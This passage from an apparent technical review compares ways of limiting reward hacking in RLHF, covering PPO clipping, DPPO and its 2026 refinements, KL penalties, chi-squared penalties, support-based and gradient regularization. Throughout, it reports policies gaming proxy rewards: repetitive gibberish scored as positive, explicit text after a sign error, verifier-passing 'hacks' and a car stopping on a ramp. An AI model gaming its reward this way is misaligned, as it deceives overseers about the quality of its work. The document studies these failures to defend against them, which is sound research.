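$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \min\left(\frac{1}{M_1}-1,\; M_2-1\right)$$

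With ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation is at most 0.2.

The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues assume a limit only on the sampled action's ratio, while Sun and colleagues assume one on the ratios of all actions. The colour example breaks Sun and colleagues' condition, since the ratio for "green" is 2.5. If every ratio were at least 0.8, the KL divergence would be bounded too, at 0.22 nats. But Sun and colleagues found that PPO doesn't keep all the ratios in range in practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, the ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.48 with the clipping range that worked best, 0.9 to 1.1. The formula then limits total variation to 3.48, which is more than its maximum possible value.

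Typical updates are still small. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated humanoid and found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, while the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small compared with the 0.07 that TRPO allowed. Clipping can't fully explain this small divergence, because every ratio starts at 1, so the first gradient step on each batch is unclipped and its size depends on the optimizer's settings. Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of its code, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. These details also changed how the KL divergence developed over a run.

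In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues removed clipping from PPO on robotics tasks and found that a small learning rate still kept successive policies close in KL divergence. They concluded that clipping mainly helps by damping extreme gradients, which come from a few samples with very large ratios or advantages. PPO's updates there were therefore modest on average but occasionally extreme, and clipping was only part of what kept them modest.

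### Limits designed for language models

The ratio is a worse guide for language models than it is in robotics, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them very unlikely. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with one rare token and one common one. The table covers the case where the rare token has a positive advantage and the common token has a negative one.

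| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | Blocks any further rise | Allows a further fall |
| Limit of 0.15 on the change in probability | Allows a further rise | Blocks any further fall |

The common token's change is 19 times as large, yet PPO clips only the rare token. The last row shows divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the replacement Qi and colleagues propose. DPPO keeps PPO's one-sided rule but blocks an update away from the old probability only when the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions exceeds a threshold.

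Computing that divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO has two ways to approximate it. The simpler version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, as in the table, so it misses the shift from "red" to "green" in the colour example, where that probability doesn't change. The fuller version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest together. In one run, the top 20 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two versions performed about equally well.

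Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually solve them all. DPPO came close, while methods with no limit on the update improved at first and then collapsed, despite very low learning rates. The usual training set-up contributes to the collapse because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and their probabilities differ slightly even when the weights are identical. Without a suitable limit, this mismatch grew until training failed.

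Training became stable when the researchers blocked only the updates that lowered the probability of a token with a negative advantage after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. This is good evidence that a per-update limit matters and that its form matters too.

Three papers refined DPPO in June and July 2026:

- Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replaced the on-off rule with a smooth one. As a token moves away from its old probability its gradient shrinks, and beyond the threshold the gradient reverses and pulls it back. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings they tried. Training with no limit sometimes did well, but accuracy fell during training in three of the six, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17.
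- Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set tighter limits on early tokens, because every later token depends on them. They also gave each response a budget for the divergence that builds up from token to token. On a 30-billion-parameter model this scored 54.8% on recent papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 49.2% for DPPO and 38.2% for GRPO.
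- Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, changed how the algorithm decides whether an update points outward. DPPO looks only at the sampled token, and the new test predicts whether the divergence of the whole distribution will grow. The two tests disagreed on about 82 of the 1,435 tokens outside the limit in an average batch. Among the disputed updates that each test let through, the divergence then grew in 34.2% of cases under the new test and 36.9% under the old one.

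All three papers report training stability and scores on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Such checks leave a model much less to exploit than a learned reward model does, so these results have little bearing on reward hacking. Like PPO, the new limits also measure change from the policy that generated the current batch. Even the cumulative budget of Mao and colleagues adds up this change only within a single response, not over the course of training.

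### Where an ideal limit would lead

The three-response example already assumed ideally controlled updates, and the exploiting response still took over. A stricter limit changes only the timing in that example. Because the updates compound, the policy after $k$ of them depends only on $k/\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 20 to 200 makes each update about a tenth as large, so the true reward peaks at the same height around update 320 instead of update 32, and update 800 produces exactly the policy that update 80 produced before. A real network would not match its earlier policies so exactly, since smaller steps follow the gradient more closely and the random samples would differ, but the limit on each update would still not depend on the starting model.

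Tightening a limit on KL divergence also slows the policy less than proportionally. Divergence grows with the square of distance, so cutting the limit to a quarter only halves the length of each step, and twice as many updates take the policy equally far. Gao and colleagues observed a corresponding pattern in their PPO runs without a KL penalty, where divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

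If the number of updates is fixed, a stricter limit reduces exploitation because the policy has changed less by the time training ends. Stopping earlier would have much the same effect, but both approaches also give up some real improvement. For example, when Zhou and colleagues tightened the threshold from 0.15 to 0.05, every method they tested did worse on the AIME problems, where the reward was reliable.

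A more accurate limit might even speed up exploitation. If clipping held exactly, a token's probability could grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per round, and would need 26 rounds to go from 0.0001 to 0.01. DPPO with a threshold of 0.15 allows the same rise in a single round. Qi and colleagues want to allow such fast rises because the tokens that clipping blocked most often in their mathematics runs included numerals and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which help in working through a problem. But a rare token that begins an exploit could rise just as quickly if the reward model scores the result highly.

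The most direct evidence on the objection is their test of DPPO with a learned reward model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPPO and with GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping, and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares the answers with those of a reference model.

| | Initial model | GRPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, step 150 | – | 36.7 | 51.3 |
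| Reward model's score, step 450 | – | 45.2 | 70.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length, step 150 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 80.9% |

At step 150, DPPO was ahead on both the reward model's score and AlpacaEval, so the better limit brought a real gain as well as a higher proxy reward. Later checkpoints scored higher on the reward model but lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues called this decline a sign of reward hacking, which the stricter trust region had not prevented, and chose the step-150 checkpoint because of it. Reward also rose more slowly under GRPO's cruder limit, and after 450 steps it was still below DPPO's after 150.

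These results come from one model and one reward model, and AlpacaEval's judge has its own biases. The published win rates are all from step 150, so they can't show whether DPPO loses more or less quality than GRPO for the same rise in proxy reward.

### The unexplained benefit of PPO's own limit

The best evidence for the objection is a remark by Gao and colleagues. PPO's own limit indirectly slows movement away from the starting model, and this appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did. They wrote, "We do not know why".

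If that is right, per-update limits have an effect that the compounding argument leaves out. In that argument, a limit only changes how fast the policy moves along a fixed path, but a real limit may also change the path. Clipping, for example, acts on individual tokens and might hold back some kinds of exploit more than others. The difference could also come from the explicit penalty. In the same experiments, adding one widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their other runs.

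The remark comes from experiments that had another purpose. Gao and colleagues varied the explicit KL penalty but not the strictness of PPO's own limit, and they mostly kept PPO's default settings. They warned that their results on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to such settings. The gold score still fell under PPO's limit alone, so any protection the limit gave was partial.

A direct test would train several policies against the same proxy reward model, changing only the per-update limit, and compare their gold scores at equal proxy reward. If the limit affects only the speed of training, the scores should match. If a stricter limit gave a higher gold score, Gao and colleagues' remark would point to a real defence against reward hacking. This comparison appears in neither their experiments nor the 2026 work on DPPO and its successors.

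## First view: keep the model close to where it started

The usual defence against reward hacking is the KL penalty, which is mainly meant to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. In the simplest version of RLHF, that means near the starting model, because the starting model generates all the responses that people compare. Stiennon and colleagues gave this reason for the penalty in 2020. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces it as a guard against policies that exploit the reward model's errors.

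Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories without keeping it close to where it started. The reward was the score of a classifier trained to recognize positive product reviews. In all six published samples, from three different openings, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for unpredictable output only produced different gibberish, so encouraging variety was not enough to keep the model writing natural language.

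It is hard to measure how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the starting model. The reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained agreed with labelers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from RLHF-trained policies. That is close to the rate at which researchers on the project agreed with each other, which was about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy. The clear failure, the "pls halp" summaries, came from a policy much further out, about 250 nats from the starting model. With a limit of 48 tokens per summary, that is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was over 100 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

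### Choosing the weight

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. They found that runs with the same weight $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For their story tasks they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the weight:

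$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error $e_t$ is 0.1 and the weight rises by 1%. If the policy is at 15, the error would be 0.5, but the clip function reduces it to 0.2 and the weight rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, the weight doubles in 35 steps. When the policy is closer to the starting model than the target allows, the weight falls in the same way.

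Later OpenAI projects mostly used a fixed weight. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing the weight "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence that the team considered reasonable. Ouyang and colleagues compared weights by asking people to rate the resulting models, and found that weights of 0 and 2 both did poorly.

| Source | Task | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
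| Ziegler and colleagues | Positive story continuations | Target of 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Vividly descriptive continuations | Target of 6 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of news and of Reddit posts | Weights of 0.1 and 0.03 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Weight of 0.05 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Summaries of books | Weight of 0.02 in most runs |
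| Ouyang and colleagues | General instructions | Best ratings at weights of about 0.01 to 0.02 |

The weights in the table aren't directly comparable because reward models differ in scale. A weight is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the starting model. If a developer doubles every score and also doubles the weight, the best policy stays the same.

### A fixed anchor and a moving one

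A penalty on moving away from the previous policy lets updates compound. With the starting model as the reference point, the same algebra applies to the whole of training at once, and the penalized objective has a single optimum,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

and further updates bring the policy closer to this optimum instead of pushing it further out. Setting a weight and setting a limit on KL divergence are two ways of choosing from the same family of policies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that for any limit, some weight leads to the policy with the highest reward within it.

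By their formulas, the optimum lies $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the starting model if the scores of that model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a weight of 0.1 would put the optimum 50 nats away, and a weight of 0.03 more than 500. The real distances are probably smaller, because part of the spread in scores is between prompts and real scores won't stay normally distributed so far into the tail. Still, such weights allow a policy to move far from the starting model, and a run may well end before it gets near the optimum. This would fit the finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would.

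In the three-response example, a weight of 0.625 on divergence from the starting model would make the policy at update 32 the optimum. (Each update in the example had a weight of 20, and 20/32 is 0.625.) Training could then continue indefinitely with the true reward at its peak of 0.59. But a developer would need to know the true reward to find this weight, since the proxy reward keeps rising as the weight falls. Setting the weight too low also does much more harm than setting it too high. The true reward settles at 0.48 if the weight is doubled, still well above the initial 0.30, but at −0.33 if the weight is halved.

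The best weight depends on details that a developer can't easily observe. Suppose the starting model produced the exploiting response once in a million samples instead of once in a thousand, with the good response making up the difference. The best weight would then be about 0.25, for a true reward of 0.94. In the original example, a weight of 0.25 produces the policy in the row for update 80, which exploits the reward model 90% of the time. A developer who read a hundred samples from each starting model would probably not see the exploiting response from either.

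Some developers run RLHF in several rounds and change the reference model between them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the first round used the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference, and the second used the model produced by the first. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does the same. Changing the reference lets the model's drift compound again from round to round. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward and penalty weight stay the same, two rounds have the same effect as one round at half the weight. In the example, a second round at the ideal weight of 0.625 would take the true reward from 0.59 to −0.33.

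*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that moving the anchor after each round effectively weakens the penalty. The practice makes more sense when developers collect new comparisons between rounds, because the reward model then has training data near the new anchor.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalizes. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Maximizing the penalized objective then means searching for the policy closest to the posterior in KL divergence, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo*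 (2026) uses the same equivalence for agents that take a series of actions.

On this reading, a lower weight makes a score count as stronger evidence. In the three-response example, the exploiting response starts at odds of 1 to 700 against the ordinary one and scores three points higher. At a weight of 0.625, this lead multiplies the odds by $e^{4.8}$, or about 122, raising them to roughly 1 to 6. At a weight of 0.25, it multiplies them by about 163,000, making the exploiting response over 200 times as likely as the ordinary one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the evidence as absolute truth.

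Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward model, because nobody would want a general-purpose language model that wrote only its highest-scoring response. The penalty preserves the starting model's fluency and variety, since the posterior is a reweighted version of the prior.

They also see a benefit in how the Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, since either step can go wrong independently. Reward hacking is mainly a fault in the target, because when the scores are wrong, the posterior itself puts too much probability on bad responses. A better training algorithm would only approximate this faulty target more closely.

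The Bayesian view also exposes a weakness in the argument that the penalty is needed because scores become less reliable on unfamiliar text. A Bayesian who believed this would give less weight to scores on unfamiliar text, but the formula multiplies the prior probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ with the same $\beta$ for every response. A rare response starts with a low prior probability, but its score counts as much as any other. The theory also doesn't determine $\beta$, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. They also acknowledge that a policy can exploit a reward model that people have successfully attacked with adversarial examples.

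### What closeness guarantees

A policy that stays close enough to its starting model can't do much worse than that model, whatever is wrong with the reward model. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. The total variation between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, and the average of a bounded quantity can't change by more than its range times the total variation. For the true reward $R$, this gives

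$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}}[R]\big| \;\le\; (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}})}$$

The guarantee needs no assumption about the reward model, but it runs out quickly.

| Policy | KL from the starting model (nats) | Largest possible change in average true reward, as a share of its range |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that barely moves | 0.02 | 10% |
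| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 31% |
| Three-response example at its peak | 0.45 | 47% |
| Best-of-20 | 2.05 | No limit below 100% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive continuations | 6 (target) | No limit below 100% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive continuations | 10 (target) | No limit below 100% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, over-optimized summaries | About 250 | No limit below 100% |

Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, and keeping the best of 20 samples already exceeds that. The sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit at 6 nats, but it is 99.9% of the range.

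A limit on KL divergence also determines how rare a kind of response the policy can adopt exclusively. If the starting model produces a kind of response with total probability $q$, a policy that produces only that kind has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/q)$ nats from the starting model. The divergence is exactly $\log(1/q)$ if the policy keeps the relative frequencies of those responses. With a limit of 6 nats, a policy could write exclusively in a way that the starting model does once in about 400 samples. With a limit of 10 nats, the figure is once in about 22,000.

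A real policy wouldn't use all of its permitted KL divergence on exploits, because legitimate changes add to the divergence too. Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations were 24 tokens long, so a target of 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token, which is not much for a consistent change of tone. But a limit strict enough for the guarantee would also block most useful training, because the inequality limits improvement as much as harm. At 0.02 nats, the average true reward can't rise by more than a tenth of its range either.

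The guarantee also covers only averages. An average of 0.02 nats over all prompts could mean 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest, so the policy could behave very differently on a small class of prompts. And the guarantee holds only if the true reward has a finite range. The proxy reward may not have one, and if its errors are occasionally enormous, it can rise a lot while the policy hardly changes.

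### Distance without direction

The penalty can preserve the starting model's language without preserving the quality of its content, as Ziegler and colleagues found through a coding error. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labelers would rate lowest, while the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening, but its output was not gibberish.

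Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this limitation mathematically. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check, such as a set of tests for code, replaces the reward model. The check gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. They assume it accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

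The first result limits how far the policy can move. Suppose training follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective, which is the acceptance rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The objective starts at the initial acceptance rate $p_0$, because the divergence is initially zero, and it never decreases. Since the acceptance rate can't exceed 1, the divergence can't exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$. By Pinsker's inequality, this also limits how much the probability of a hack can change.

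With an initial acceptance rate of 50% and a weight of 0.05, the limit on the divergence is 10 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. A weight of 25 lowers the limit to 0.02 nats, but even the best policy then has an acceptance rate of only 51%. The limit is loose, though. At a weight of 2.5, the optimal policy is also only about 0.02 nats from the initial model, and its acceptance rate is 60%.

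Whether hacks become more or less common depends heavily on the starting model, as the formula for the optimum shows. Correct responses and hacks both receive a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them on each prompt doesn't change. If half the starting model's responses to a prompt are accepted and one in 20 of those is a hack, then hacks make up 2.5% of its responses. With a penalty weight of 0.05, nearly every response is accepted at the optimum and one in 20 is still a hack, so hacks rise to about 5%. A learned reward model can make this worse by scoring a hack above a correct response, which shifts the ratio towards hacks.

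Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct responses rarer. They imagine swapping the hidden labels on accepted responses, so that correct ones count as hacks and hacks count as correct. The check's rewards and the KL penalty would stay the same, so training would proceed identically. A correction that makes hacks rarer under the original labels would therefore make correct responses rarer under the swapped ones.

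The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, so a KL penalty can still work well on a particular task. If developers have good reason to believe that the starting model rarely hacks, they can dismiss the swapped labels, under which most of its accepted responses would be hacks. But Moya and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can amplify hacking that a model learned during earlier fine-tuning, so developers need to check each starting model.

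## Second view: change how closeness is measured, or where training settles

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, regardless of direction. Some researchers think the policy should still be restrained, but in a different way. One proposal penalizes responses far more heavily if they were rare under the starting model, and another discourages text unlike the reward model's training data. A more recent proposal doesn't use distance and instead steers training away from places where the reward changes abruptly.

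### A correlation that breaks

People trust a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the situations they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, therefore defines reward hacking by a correlation between the proxy and the true reward that holds under a base policy and breaks under optimization.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which an algorithm controls a few of the cars joining a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two correlate when cars drive as people do. Training on the proxy taught a car to stop on the ramp for good. Highway traffic no longer slowed down for merging cars, so average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in human driving did not reflect it.

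Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two rewards can come apart. The limit uses a policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. It also uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y \frac{(P(y)-Q(y))^2}{Q(y)}$$

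Let $c$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and let $\sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}$ be their standard deviations under it. Write $\Delta J$ for the change in average reward from the starting policy to a new policy $\pi$. If $\pi$ does nothing that the starting policy never does, then

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\mathrm{true}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\mathrm{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{start}})}\right)$$

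The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. Subtracting $c$ times the true reward from the proxy then leaves a part that is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy and has variance $1-c^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of this part by at most the square root in the formula. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

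In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.963. At update 32 the chi-squared divergence is 3.3, and the theorem guarantees that the true reward has risen by at least 0.28. It has risen by 0.29. By update 80 the divergence is 819, and the theorem guarantees only that the true reward has fallen by no more than 1.13. It has fallen by 1.11.

### Chi-squared against KL

The theorem suggests a new training objective, the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A policy that maximizes this objective can't have a lower true reward than the starting policy, because the starting policy is always an option and has zero divergence.

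The two divergences differ most on rare responses. The table compares them on two policies, each with two possible outcomes. One is the colour-naming policy from the first section, and the other either exploits the reward model or doesn't.

| Change in probability | KL (nats) | $\chi^2$ | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Exploit from 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
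| Exploit from 0.1% to 50% | 2.8 | 249 | 15.8 |
| Exploit from 0.1% to 100% | 6.9 | 999 | 31.6 |

The first two changes have the same KL divergence, although one is an ordinary shift in taste and the other makes an exploit a hundred times as common. The second has 15 times the chi-squared divergence of the first. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so the chi-squared penalty on a response grows exponentially with that logarithm.

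This changes which policy is best. A KL penalty lets each response's probability grow exponentially with its score. With the chi-squared objective, the best policy drops responses that score below some cutoff, and above it the probability grows only linearly with the score. In the three-response example, $\lambda$ is 0.126, and the best policy gives the good response 96.9% of the time and the exploiting one 3.1%. Its true reward is 0.94, compared with at most 0.59 for any KL weight.

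However, $\lambda$ depends on the correlation. In the example, doubling $\lambda$ gives a true reward of 0.97, but halving it moves all the probability to the exploiting response, for a true reward of −1. A developer would have to estimate the correlation from samples, and a hundred samples would probably not include the exploiting response. The reward model scores the other two responses correctly, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

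The guarantee also weakens quickly with distance. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so a policy 6 nats from its starting model has a divergence of at least 402. With the example's correlation, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 5.4 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. At 10 nats, it would have to rise by about 40. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, whatever the correlation, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets a positive guarantee.

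### Measuring states as well as actions

Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures because small changes in actions can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy can stay close to the starting policy at every dose, giving slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. With a KL penalty on actions, the median true reward was −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the starting policy's −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised it to −47.6, and training on the true reward reached −43.4.

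When a chatbot answers a single prompt, comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing response probabilities, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. The distinction could matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools, where the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The paper's RLHF experiment tested only the switch from KL to chi-squared.

That experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds. A separate language model compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

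| | Median gold score | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | – | – |
| KL penalty, best weight | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| Chi-squared penalty, best weight | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

The medians differ only slightly. The steadier results with chi-squared look more important, although the very wide range for KL comes from one run out of five that exploited the reward model. Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of weights. The researchers tried nine weights for each penalty. With chi-squared, five of them produced models that beat the starting model, and the largest of the five was 100 times the smallest. With KL, only two did, and they were about a factor of three apart. A wide range of workable weights is an advantage because the researchers picked the best weights by gold score, which a developer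 wouldn't have. The theorem can't be used to set the weight here, because these runs penalized the chi-squared divergence itself and not its square root.

### Staying within the reward model's data

A chi-squared penalty still measures distance from the starting model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that the policy should instead stay within the range of text that the reward model trained on. This range may not match the set of responses that a KL limit allows. A tight limit can exclude responses that the reward model would score accurately, while a loose one allows responses that it can't score accurately.

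To map the range, they train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score responses. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as unsupported if this predictor gives it a probability below 0.0001. The value network learns a very low value for any response that continues from such a token, so PPO trains the policy to avoid these tokens. Supported tokens keep their usual values, so the policy is not penalized for moving far from the starting model within supported text.

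Dai and colleagues tested whether the proxy is less accurate outside the boundary. They collected responses from ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy's ranking matched the gold model's in 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and in 58.1% when they didn't. Two repetitions gave gaps of 9 and 16 percentage points.

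They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against proxies of three sizes. With their method, the gold score kept rising throughout, even at KL divergences where runs with a KL penalty had begun to over-optimize. In another test, GPT-4o judged the answers instead of a gold model. Plain PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the initial model after 79 steps but 46.8% after 158, while their method's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. This test did not include a run with a KL penalty.

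Familiar text can still get the wrong score. The proxy misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs, and the paper proves only that training finds the supported policy that is best by the proxy's measure. Judging one token at a time also allows unusual combinations of ordinary tokens. A response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, occurs about once in a thousand samples. That is as rare as the exploiting response in the example, yet each token's probability is 5,000 times the threshold. Dai and colleagues say that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that prompts unlike those in its training data need further study.

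### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change to the response makes the score collapse. For example, a wrong answer might get a high score only because of some odd formatting. Their approach doesn't require knowing where the reward model's data lies.

The argument assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so that similar responses deserve similar scores. If a reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Suppose the true scores of two such responses can differ by at most $a$, but the reward model puts them more than $K$ apart, with $K > a$. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs that the policy generates are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

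$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2\,p$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. With $a = 0.1$, $K = 2$ and one pair in ten affected, that is an excess of at least 0.025. A policy on a narrow peak produces many such pairs, while one on a broad plateau produces few.

To favour plateaus, they subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the training objective:

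$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\theta) - \eta\,\|\nabla J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\theta)\|^2$$

A narrow peak has steep sides, so a policy climbing one passes through large gradients, which this penalty discourages. The penalty's formula doesn't include the starting model.

Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm estimates it. It computes the ordinary gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two. On mathematics problems, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

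The theory assumes that the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution over a continuous space, where the distance between two actions is clear. Language models produce discrete text, and the assumption of gradual change is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin an answer. A more basic problem is that a reward peak can be broad and still be wrong. A reward model that favours long summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues' did, may raise its score a little with each added phrase, so neighbouring responses share the error and the score changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case their penalty could even encourage reward hacking, and that watching the gradient could mislead developers, though they didn't see this in their experiments.

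### Results with reward models, rules and judges

The experiments used Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models. For general instructions, the researchers took prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset and had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provide the preferences for training the reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates by policy size.

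| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty outperformed the KL penalty at every model size, most clearly at 3 billion parameters. The researchers tried only two KL weights at that size, so better tuning might narrow the gap. At 1.5 billion parameters, they repeated the whole pipeline three times, including reward model training, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time.

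They also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Both versions added small rewards for correct formatting. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models solved.

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
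|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
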